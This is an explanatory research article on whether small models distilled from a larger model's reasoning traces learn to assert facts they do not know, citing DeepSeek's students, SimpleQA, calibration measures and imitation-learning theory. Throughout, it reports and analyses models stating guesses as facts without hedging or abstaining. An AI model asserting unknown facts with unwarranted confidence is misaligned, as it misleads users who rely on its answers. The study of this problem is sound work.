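# Do small models trained on a larger model's reasoning learn to assert facts they do not know?

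## Distilled reasoning models and what it means for a model to know a fact

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model to work through problems step by step by copying a larger one. The larger model, the teacher, writes out its working on hundreds of thousands of problems, and developers train the smaller model, the student, to reproduce that text. The text a model writes before its final answer is called a reasoning trace. Distillation is cheap, and since early 2025 it has produced small models that do well at competition mathematics. Some argue that it also has a bad side effect. A large model can store far more facts than a small one, so a student that copies the way its teacher answers may state things it has no means of knowing.

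Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked a student model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, or weights) which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. In its trace, the model chose the cornetist Freddie Keppard but twice wrote that it was not sure. Its final answer named a different man, Fred Hager, with no sign of doubt. Both names are wrong. Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, although the paper lists Keppard as the right answer. One wrong answer is weak evidence that distillation caused the error, because the same model already failed about nine in ten questions on a hard trivia test before distillation.

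### How DeepSeek made its students

That student came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose method many developers have since copied. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. R1 got much of its skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. DeepSeek then trained six students on R1's output, starting from Alibaba's open Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. The students have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

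In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the training text by having an intermediate version of R1 write several responses to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. They checked correctness with fixed rules where the answer allowed it, and otherwise had DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compare the response with a reference answer. They also discarded responses whose reasoning mixed languages or rambled. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly reused from V3's training data. For some of these, V3 wrote a chain of thought before answering.

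The filter kept a reasoning trace if its final answer was correct. It did not check whether the student model could have known the facts used along the way. All six students, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, got the same 800,000 examples.

They learned from them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show how this follows from the older idea of matching two probability distributions. Write p_T(y | x) for the probability that the teacher gives response y to prompt x, and p_S(y | x) for the student's. The ideal is to minimise the divergence between them:

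Σ_y p_T(y | x) [log p_T(y | x) − log p_S(y | x)]

The first term inside the brackets does not depend on the student, so it can be ignored in training. Nobody can compute the sum over every possible response, so developers use a single sampled response ŷ instead. This gives the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p_S(ŷ | x), which is the sum of the losses on each token (a word or a piece of one). A token that the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6. An unfamiliar name in a trace therefore adds far more to the loss than a familiar word does.

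Guo and colleagues trained the students for two to three passes over the data. They did not add a reinforcement learning stage, though they expected it to improve the models substantially, so they never scored the students' own answers during training. They reported the students' results only on mathematics, programming and science questions. The smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* reports factual recall for the teacher but not for the students.

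In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student writes the response, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This corrects the student on text it produces itself. But the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, and Yan and colleagues point out that comparing the two models' probabilities fails when the models split text into different tokens. SFT needs only the teacher's text, which helps explain its popularity.

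In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud released DASD-4B-Thinking, a student with 4 billion parameters trained on 448,000 responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They favoured responses to which the teacher assigned a high probability and the student a low one, because such examples were associated with better test results. The student may assign a low probability to a response because it contains an unfamiliar step of reasoning or an unfamiliar fact, and selecting by probability alone does not distinguish between the two. In a short last stage, the student began responses and the teacher finished them, which reduced the reliance on pure imitation.

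Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model trained partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling, which is three and a half times its size. Inkling-Small outperformed Inkling on reasoning and programming tasks, but Inkling remained better on knowledge coverage and factuality. The company had also changed the smaller model's pre-training data and added two weeks of reinforcement learning, so distillation alone did not produce this pattern. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if skills pass to a smaller model more easily than facts do.

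### What a small model knows

A model's stored knowledge consists of the facts it can produce from its weights, without documents or search. According to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), a model can store only about two bits of knowledge per parameter. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models are more accurate on factual questions that have more relevant documents in the training data, and that larger models do better on questions with few.

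"Knows" is still ambiguous, because a model may encode a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro had encoded the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but recalled them less reliably. This may not hold for a model with 7 billion parameters, which has less capacity to store facts. For the question of distillation, it is useful to count a fact as unknown only if the student model cannot produce it before fine-tuning, however many times one samples it. A fact that surfaces in one attempt out of ten counts as known, even though the student does not recall it reliably.

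Researchers measure what a model knows with closed-book tests, which ask questions without giving the model anything to read. The one that appears most often in this debate is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong and a second person, answering independently, agreed with the question writer's answer. They put the remaining error rate at around 3%. Because of how they chose the questions, a low score on SimpleQA shows little beyond ignorance of obscure facts.

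TriviaQA is older and easier. Its makers designed it as a reading test with a passage for each question, but Yao and colleagues gave models the 17,944 questions from one portion without the passages. Wei and colleagues consider it too easy for leading models, but it is still somewhat useful for testing small ones. Qwen2.5-14B, the starting point for one of DeepSeek's students, missed more than a third of the questions. On SimpleQA, that model got 5.1% right before distillation, while DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, got 28.5%. These scores are a fair measure of the gap in knowledge between student and teacher, and they also show how much the teacher does not know.

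### Three meanings of "confident"

A hallucination here is a false factual claim that a model offers as an answer from stored knowledge. People often call such claims confident, which can mean three different things.

People who say a model asserts facts it does not know may mean that it answered when it could have said "I don't know". SimpleQA measures this by sorting responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got 5.1% of questions right, declined 75.3% and got 19.6% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right, declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong. The two models knew about equally little, but GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many false answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, declined 28.5%, so a model can reason at length and still abstain.

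How often a model should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of p for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing never lowers the score.

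A model can also express confidence through its wording. "Possibly Fred Hager" and "It was founded by Fred Hager" are both attempts to answer, but if Hager is wrong, only the second would mislead a careful reader. SimpleQA does not measure this difference, because its grader marks any answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect, even a hedged one. A student model that lost its hedges in distillation but was otherwise unchanged would therefore get the same score.

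In the remaining sense, confidence is a number. Researchers can ask a model to state how sure it is as a percentage, or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes back. Wei and colleagues did both, asking each question 100 times for the second measure. Yao and colleagues asked ten times, so a model that gave one name seven times had a confidence of 0.7 in that name. The two measures can disagree. Every model that Wei and colleagues tested overstated its confidence when asked for a percentage, but for OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

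A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.5. If 45 of the 60 (75%) are right, the model is overconfident in that bin by 0.15. If 24 of the 40 (60%) are right, it is underconfident in that bin by 0.10. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

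ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction by its sign. In the example, mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.69, a gap of only 0.05. The gap is small because underconfidence in one bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other.

A well-calibrated model can still bluff. A model that answers every question with a measured confidence of 0.1 and is right a tenth of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Yet unless it declines to answer or expresses its doubt, it states a falsehood as fact in nine out of ten answers.

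### The argument in three links

The case against reasoning distillation needs three things to be true:

1. The teacher's traces contain or rely on facts that the student lacks.
2. Training on those traces teaches the student to answer anyway, as if it had the facts.
3. The habit carries over to questions outside the training data.

Suppose a larger model's reasoning trace states that Michio Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, which the student model has never learned. Fine-tuning on that trace makes the student more likely to answer "Michio Sugeno" when asked who won the award that year. It may also make the student more likely to answer any question about an obscure prize with a name. Such a student would give a plausible name even when asked about a prize that no trace mentioned.

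Each link can fail without the others. The first may fail because mathematics and programming make up three quarters of DeepSeek's examples, and a student may already know most of the theorems and commands those traces use. Rare facts are more likely to appear in the general-purpose fifth of the examples, but DeepSeek's breakdown by subject does not count the factual questions there separately. The second link would fail if the student memorised the new fact, gaining a true belief without learning to assert facts it does not know.

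The third link matters most to users, because they mostly ask about things that no trace covered. It is also easy to test badly. If a student used to decline obscure questions and now guesses, its accuracy can stay the same or rise slightly while it gives many more false answers. To catch this, a test has to count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

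## The theoretical argument that imitating a better-informed teacher produces false claims

The worry about imitation predates reasoning distillation. Gao (2021) stated it in general form in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, when models were mostly copying people. Behavior cloning means learning to act by copying a demonstrator's actions, without feedback on the learner's own actions. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text is one form of it. The demonstrator and the learner rarely know the same things, and cloning does not correct for the difference, so the learner becomes too confident where the demonstrator knew more and too cautious where the demonstrator knew less.

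Suppose a model imitates a person who has more common sense than it does. The person seldom needs to ask about everyday matters, so the model will ask just as seldom, even though it knows less about them. Where the person would have relied on something the model lacks, the model guesses and continues as confidently as the person would have. Nothing in the output marks the guess, which Gao considers the worst part. A developer could try to put all the missing information in the prompt, but would get no warning if they forgot some of it.

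Gao's argument also applies when the teacher and student see the same prompt, as they do in distillation. Gao gives the example of a person who is quick at mental arithmetic and can use a calculator for a small fee, but rarely does. A model that copies this habit will rarely use the calculator either, and if it is worse at arithmetic, it will get sums wrong that it could have checked. The model makes these errors even though it sees the same numbers as the person. A difference in what the two can work out or recall is enough to cause such errors, and a large model and a small one differ in both.

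### Why a perfect imitator guesses

Let x be a response and h the fact that the demonstrator relied on to write it. The learner does not know h, but it can give each possibility a probability P(h). Write P(x | h) for the probability that a demonstrator who knows h would respond with x. The learner's best prediction of the demonstrator's response is then

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student towards this average, because the expected loss is lowest when the student gives each response the probability that the teacher would produce it, given only the information available to the student.

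Suppose a writer picks a value of h at random according to P(h), then writes what a demonstrator who knew that h would write. The chance of picking a particular h and then writing x is P(h) × P(x | h). Adding this up over every h gives the total chance of writing x, which is the same sum as for a perfect imitator. A perfect imitator therefore produces responses with the same frequencies as someone who makes up the missing fact and then writes as if they had looked it up, though it need not go through these two steps internally.

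Suppose a teacher always answers questions about a certain prize correctly, in the form "The winner was" followed by a name. The student can narrow the winner down to four people, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that imitates the teacher as well as possible gives the four names at those rates. If the probabilities are accurate, its answer is correct with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The student never writes "I don't know" or "possibly", because the teacher never does, whoever the winner is. For answers containing those phrases, P(x | h) is zero for every h, so the sum is also zero.

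Despite the title of Gao's essay, this student is well calibrated but still states guesses as facts. It gives the first name in 40% of attempts, and that name has a 40% chance of being right. The argument therefore predicts too many unhedged assertions and too few abstentions. It does not predict that the student will repeat an answer more often than its accuracy warrants, so a test that measures confidence only by repeated sampling could miss the effect.

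### When a guess becomes evidence

Two months earlier, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind had analysed a closely related mistake in *Shaking the foundations*. Their first example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not give the prize's location before each choice. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins.

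When the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, as the sum above implies. But in the records, the expert's choice always showed where the prize was, so once the model has picked box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, when the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention, which in causal inference means something imposed from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, P(θ = a | a) is 1, but P(θ = a | do(a)) is 1/2.

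The effect can be strong enough to outweigh bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model, imitating the expert, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the same odds by six, so the choice and the loss together double them. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, the model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

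Ortega and colleagues use the same sum as Gao, and also note that an agent can guess the hidden variable and then act as the expert would. This amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore, and it is useful in their setting because the agent sees the result of each choice and can learn from it. But a user who asks a chatbot for the winner of a prize usually can't tell it whether its answer was right.

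The delusion matters more for a model that reasons at length. A language model reads its own earlier words the same way it reads the user's. In a good teacher's trace, a name stated early is usually correct, so later steps can build on it. A student trained on such traces may guess a name and then continue as though it had established it. This doesn't always happen. In the Red Hot Peppers example, the student guessed a name in its trace but left it out of the final answer.

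According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when the context already reveals what the expert knew. When it doesn't, the bias persists however powerful the model is and however much data it gets. That result applies less directly to facts. The prize moves from one game to the next, so studying past games does not help to find it. But the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award stays the same, so a student with enough capacity can learn the name from the teacher's text, and it is then no longer hidden. A small model, however, has limited capacity, and the training text covers only some of what the teacher knows.

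The DeepMind group also proposed counterfactual teaching, a way to train without the delusion. The agent acts, the expert shows what it would have done in the same position, and training raises the agent's probability of doing that. This requires an expert who can respond during training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from fixed recordings as an open problem, and stored reasoning traces are fixed recordings. On-policy distillation is closer to counterfactual teaching, since the teacher responds to text that the student wrote. Even then, the agent learns an average over the expert's possible actions, so it still guesses, though it may stop treating its guesses as evidence.

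### Fine-tuning as a function over stored facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 (on April 19, according to Local News Matters). According to The Decoder, he said that a language model contains a kind of graph of facts from its original training data, and that fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on this graph and outputs words.

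Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to look up facts in the graph and output them. Now suppose the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", and the graph does not contain that fact. The answer is correct, but the model cannot look it up. According to Schulman, the model then learns to answer even when it doesn't know. Conversely, training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information it has.

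The *Solo* example is not ideal, because one can guess the title from the question. But this makes it easy to see how a model might learn to state a likely word from the question as the answer, instead of learning the fact. That rule fits this example perfectly but would produce false claims about most other films.

Schulman's argument is more relevant than Gao's to questions outside the training data, because it concerns the function that training actually finds rather than the best possible imitator. On facts the model knows, a function that looks up the answer may do no better than one that produces a plausible answer whether or not the model knows the fact. Training examples containing facts the model doesn't know favour the second function.

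Developers had begun to train small models on ChatGPT's output, following the recipe of Stanford's Alpaca. According to The Decoder, Schulman also predicted that a smaller network, with a smaller graph, would learn from this output to follow instructions and give answers, but would also learn to hallucinate more often. He was talking about ordinary answers, nearly two years before DeepSeek released its distilled reasoning models. Reasoning traces add many intermediate statements, each of which may rely on a fact the student lacks.

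### An honest teacher and an unreliable student

Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, wrote up the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model has to answer from stored knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. If the model knows the answer in a training example, imitation teaches it to use its knowledge. If it does not, it may memorize that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may learn more generally to make things up.

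In the essay's short passage on distillation, Goldberg argues that the small model will learn to make up facts because it probably knows a different set of facts from the OpenAI model it copies. It may also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but the OpenAI model could not. Goldberg points out that OpenAI had put much effort into training its models to abstain when they did not know the answer. Copying their output does not transfer this skill, because the right time to abstain depends on what each model knows.

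Imitating a better-informed teacher can lead a student to make many false claims even if the teacher never makes one. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10. The student knows 30 of those 90 answers and no others. It can tell which 70 questions it can't answer, but not which 10 the teacher couldn't answer. To match the teacher's behavior as well as possible, it has to say "I don't know" to 10 of the 70 and answer the other 60. If 5% of its guesses are right, it gets 3 of those 60 right and 57 wrong.

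| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Student that imitates the teacher | 33 | 57 | 10 |
| Student that abstains whenever it doesn't know | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The student abstains exactly as often as the teacher, yet almost two thirds of its answers are false. The number of false answers depends mainly on how much less the student knows than the teacher. If the student knew 80 of the teacher's 90 answers, it would guess on only 10 questions and get 9 or 10 wrong. A teacher that guesses makes the problem only a little worse. If the teacher had guessed on the 10 questions it didn't know the answers to, the original student would have guessed on all 70 questions it didn't know and got 66 or 67 wrong instead of 57.

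The imitator is more accurate, 33% to 30%, so a developer who chose between the two students on accuracy alone would pick the one that makes 57 false claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalizing wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues do. With a penalty of p points per wrong answer, the imitator scores 33 − 57p and the student that abstains scores 30, so any p above 1/19 is enough to put the abstaining student ahead.

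A small change to the example produces Goldberg's reverse error. Suppose the student also knows 4 of the 10 answers that the teacher lacks. It then knows 34 answers, and the teacher abstained on 4 of those. The student can't tell which 4, so the best imitation is to decline 4 of the 34 at random, saying "I don't know" to four questions whose answers it knows. It still gets 33 right and 57 wrong. This error should be rare when the teacher is much larger, though the two models may come from different companies and have different training data, in which case the student may know facts the teacher lacks.

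These totals also assume that the student samples its responses at random from its probabilities. Some developers instead have the model write the most probable next word every time, which makes the number of false claims depend heavily on the teacher's phrasing. On each of its 70 unknowns, the original student gives "I don't know" a probability of 1/7 and splits the other 6/7 among all other answers. If the teacher's answers always open with a stock phrase such as "The award went to", that opening is more probable than "I don't know", so the student never abstains. If the teacher gives only a bare name, there may be no single name with a probability close to 1/7, in which case the student declines all 70. The theory predicts pressure towards false claims, but how many a real student makes depends on details such as the sampling method and the teacher's phrasing.

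### Memorizing and generalizing

The argument holds only if the student learns a general habit of answering rather than memorizing single facts, though Goldberg writes that it "provably holds". The student might instead learn a narrower habit, such as answering all questions about engineering prizes while still declining questions about jazz. If it already answered everything before fine-tuning, the teacher's text could hardly make it answer more often, and at most one could say that distillation failed to correct it.

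Readers raised a version of this objection in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One argued that Schulman meant fine-tuning that changes only the last few layers of a model and leaves its stored facts unchanged. If a developer updates all the weights, this reader said, the model learns the facts along with the answers. Fine-tuning would then resemble the original training on web text, which, according to the reader, everyone agrees does not teach a model to lie. Another reader pointed out that training on the *Solo* example makes the model more likely to say "Solo" the next time, which is the desired result.

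The second point is correct but incomplete. DeepSeek's students could well have learned some facts from their 800,000 examples. But a fact learned from one example helps a student answer only the questions that depend on that fact, whereas a habit of answering could affect every question. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the student learns the new facts or the habit faster, which researchers have since studied in fine-tuning experiments.

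The comparison with original training is weaker because people who write web pages also know things that the model does not, and a model that learns to predict their text is imitating them. Gao had already counted this as behavior cloning and blamed it for hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3. If so, updating all the weights does not by itself prevent false claims. A student may also assert things it does not know before it trains on any of the teacher's traces, so a fair test has to compare the student before and after distillation.

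### The evidence from InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that is the reverse of what Schulman's argument seems to predict. To make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained the result by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on which responses contractors preferred. In one of their charts, the models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models with reinforcement learning.

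However, the chart from Ouyang and colleagues counts hallucinations only on tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the supplied text. The model does not need to recall facts for these tasks. Goldberg had excluded them, and the analysis of hidden variables also predicts little trouble when the context reveals what the expert knew. Another reader added that the chart combines three sizes of model, and that the supervised model beat the final version of InstructGPT only at the largest size.

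The same paper has a more relevant test. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the model gets no text to consult. A response such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a version with an added instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

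| Training | True | True and informative | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning mixed with original training data | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

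Without the instruction, both models trained with reinforcement learning gave true and informative answers more than twice as often as the supervised model, which fits Schulman's account. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, also reduced GPT-3's false answers from about 72% to 49%, mostly because it gave more answers that were true but uninformative. People wrote the demonstrations, and the contractors were instructed to consider truthfulness, so the model may have learned some of their caution. The test also mainly detects models repeating popular errors they have learned, which is different from guessing at an obscure name they don't know.

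Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix the problem either at the small sizes typical of distilled students. The supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters gave true and informative answers 26.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 52.4%, but the version that also trained on the original training data, which became InstructGPT, reached only 28.5%.

### Whether the student can tell what it doesn't know

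The student in the 100-question example could recognize its own ignorance. Without that ability, it would still make false claims. It would have to imitate the teacher's 10 abstentions by declining 10 questions at random, on average 3 that it knows and 7 that it doesn't, and would get about 30 right and 60 wrong. But no training could then have produced a student with 30 right answers and no wrong ones, because the student couldn't tell which 30 answers it knew. Blaming imitation for the false claims therefore requires showing that the student had some signal of its own ignorance and learned to answer in spite of it.

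Schulman believed that such a signal exists, at least for simple questions. On this view, fine-tuning on examples can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, because whoever writes the examples doesn't know what the model knows. Reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so. The Decoder also reported Schulman's reservations. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, and OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but didn't measure how much more accurate one was than the other.

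The TruthfulQA results offer some support for a signal. With the instruction, the supervised model's false answers fell by about 70%, from 48.5% to 14.8%, while its informative true answers fell by only about a quarter. Withholding answers at random would have reduced both by about the same proportion. Part of this difference may be due to the warning about myths, which could have improved some answers instead of suppressing them. The model was also more than ten times the size of most of DeepSeek's students, and a smaller model may be worse at detecting what it does not know.

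## What reasoning traces teach a small model besides facts

The first step in the argument is that the teacher's traces contain facts the student lacks. Early evidence on what a small model learns from a better-informed one came from training on ordinary chatbot answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had shared online.

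About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. Scores on Natural Questions, used here as a closed-book test about Wikipedia topics, went the other way:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
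| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations barely improved scores on any test and sometimes lowered them, but the style transferred almost at once. GPT-4 rated 57% of the original model's outputs as authoritative in tone, compared with 99% after training on 20 million tokens and 98% for ChatGPT. Asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best imitator used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its claims were completely wrong.

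The fall in scores may overstate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply conversationally can lose points on facts it still has. The 6,000 targeted examples cover very little of Wikipedia, so the gain from them may have come mainly from teaching the models to use facts they already stored. Gudibande and colleagues showed that a confident tone can transfer without the knowledge behind it. They did not count abstentions, so they did not show that the imitators answered questions they would once have declined.

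### Skills without facts

Gudibande and colleagues also found no gain in coding or problem solving, but later work on reasoning traces did find gains. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. They also got large gains while updating fewer than 5% of the parameters, which earlier studies had found to be a poor way to teach facts. They suggest that the student learns patterns of reasoning and needs little new knowledge.

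Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 mathematics traces in various ways before training a student on them, to see which part of a trace mattered. Correct traces raised the student's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Traces that all ended in a wrong answer still raised it to 63.1%, and correct traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0%. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the gain. A student can therefore benefit from traces full of false statements, and a developer who watches only mathematics scores would hardly notice them. But the student and teacher both had 32 billion parameters, so the experiment lacked the large difference in size that worries critics of distillation.

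*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separates skill from knowledge more cleanly. The task was to look up numbers in a memorised table, using each result for the next lookup. The student, Qwen3-4B, learned from a teacher that knew the entries. When trained with the reverse divergence, it followed the step-by-step format every time but got most of the lookups wrong, writing 0135 for 8135, for example. Training with the forward divergence, which SFT approximates, taught it the right entries. Training on a teacher's output can thus convey facts as well as form, but a student can also learn to write out a lookup without knowing the entries.

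### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to find out how much of a distilled model's output comes from its teacher. They let the distilled model answer a question, then fed the answer to three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled model. For each sentence, they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to its n tokens:

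p = exp[(1/n) Σ log p_k]

They then sorted the sentences, applying these rules in order:

- Shared: all three probabilities lie within 0.1 of one another.
- Teacher: the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold, which they set between 0.1 and 0.2 depending on the model and test.
- Student: the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than the threshold.
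- Boosted: the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the distilled model differs, usually by giving the sentence a higher probability.

They applied this to three distilled models, including two of DeepSeek's, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer, and more common in correct responses than incorrect ones. In the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, boosted sentences were more common in incorrect responses.

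In mathematics, the teacher sentences were mostly operations and checks. In science, they more often inspected the reasoning or recalled relevant knowledge, so some of what students learn from their teachers involves facts. But the method does not distinguish unfamiliar facts from unfamiliar wording. Suppose the teacher gives every token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9, and the original student does the same except for one name, which it gives 0.001. The sentence scores 0.9 for the teacher and 0.46 for the student, so it counts as a teacher sentence. The scores would be the same if the low-probability token were "Wait" instead of a name. In a 40-token sentence, the same unknown name would lower the student's score only to 0.76. That gap of 0.14 is below the 0.15 threshold that Liu and colleagues used for one model on the science questions.

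The boosted group is also broader than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues describe its sentences as ones that both models could already produce, but their rule includes sentences to which both models assigned low probability. The group could therefore include a false name that the distilled model made up.

### Facts recalled along the way

The facts a model states in a trace can help or harm its final answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large Google model. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without reasoning but correctly after listing the kings in order. It still recalled the answer with reasoning turned off when the researchers gave it the list without the tenth king's name.

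False facts had the opposite effect. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, 41.4% of traces containing only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On an easier test, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. A student that copies the habit of listing related facts but gets them wrong could therefore make its final answers less accurate, though this is an inference from results on a large model.

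Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured false statements in a student model directly in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 worked answers to medical exam questions, written by DeepSeek-V3.2 with its long-reasoning mode off. Another model checked each step of the student's working for factual errors. On the 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and the expected calibration error of the answers fell from 0.096 to 0.034. But the share of steps containing an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing their source found a smaller increase of about 13 percentage points.

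Most of Jiang and colleagues' variations fit the idea that the gap in knowledge between teacher and student causes the errors. With a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, the error rate rose only to 41.1%. Students with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters got worse by 6 and 8 points, respectively, compared with 20 for the 8-billion-parameter student. But Mistral-7B, which began with a much higher error rate, made fewer errors after distillation. The researchers also did not test which of the false statements concerned facts the student had lacked, so they only inferred that ignorance caused the measured increase in errors.

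### Self-checks and hedges

Traces also contain checks. A student can check a sum by redoing it, but it can check a name only against what it remembers. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. The model can sometimes deduce a fact it has not encoded, such as where a Manchester band played its early concerts, but only from other facts it has. A student with no relevant facts can still write "let me verify that" and repeat its guess. This too is an inference, because the studies of checking did not separate known from unknown facts.

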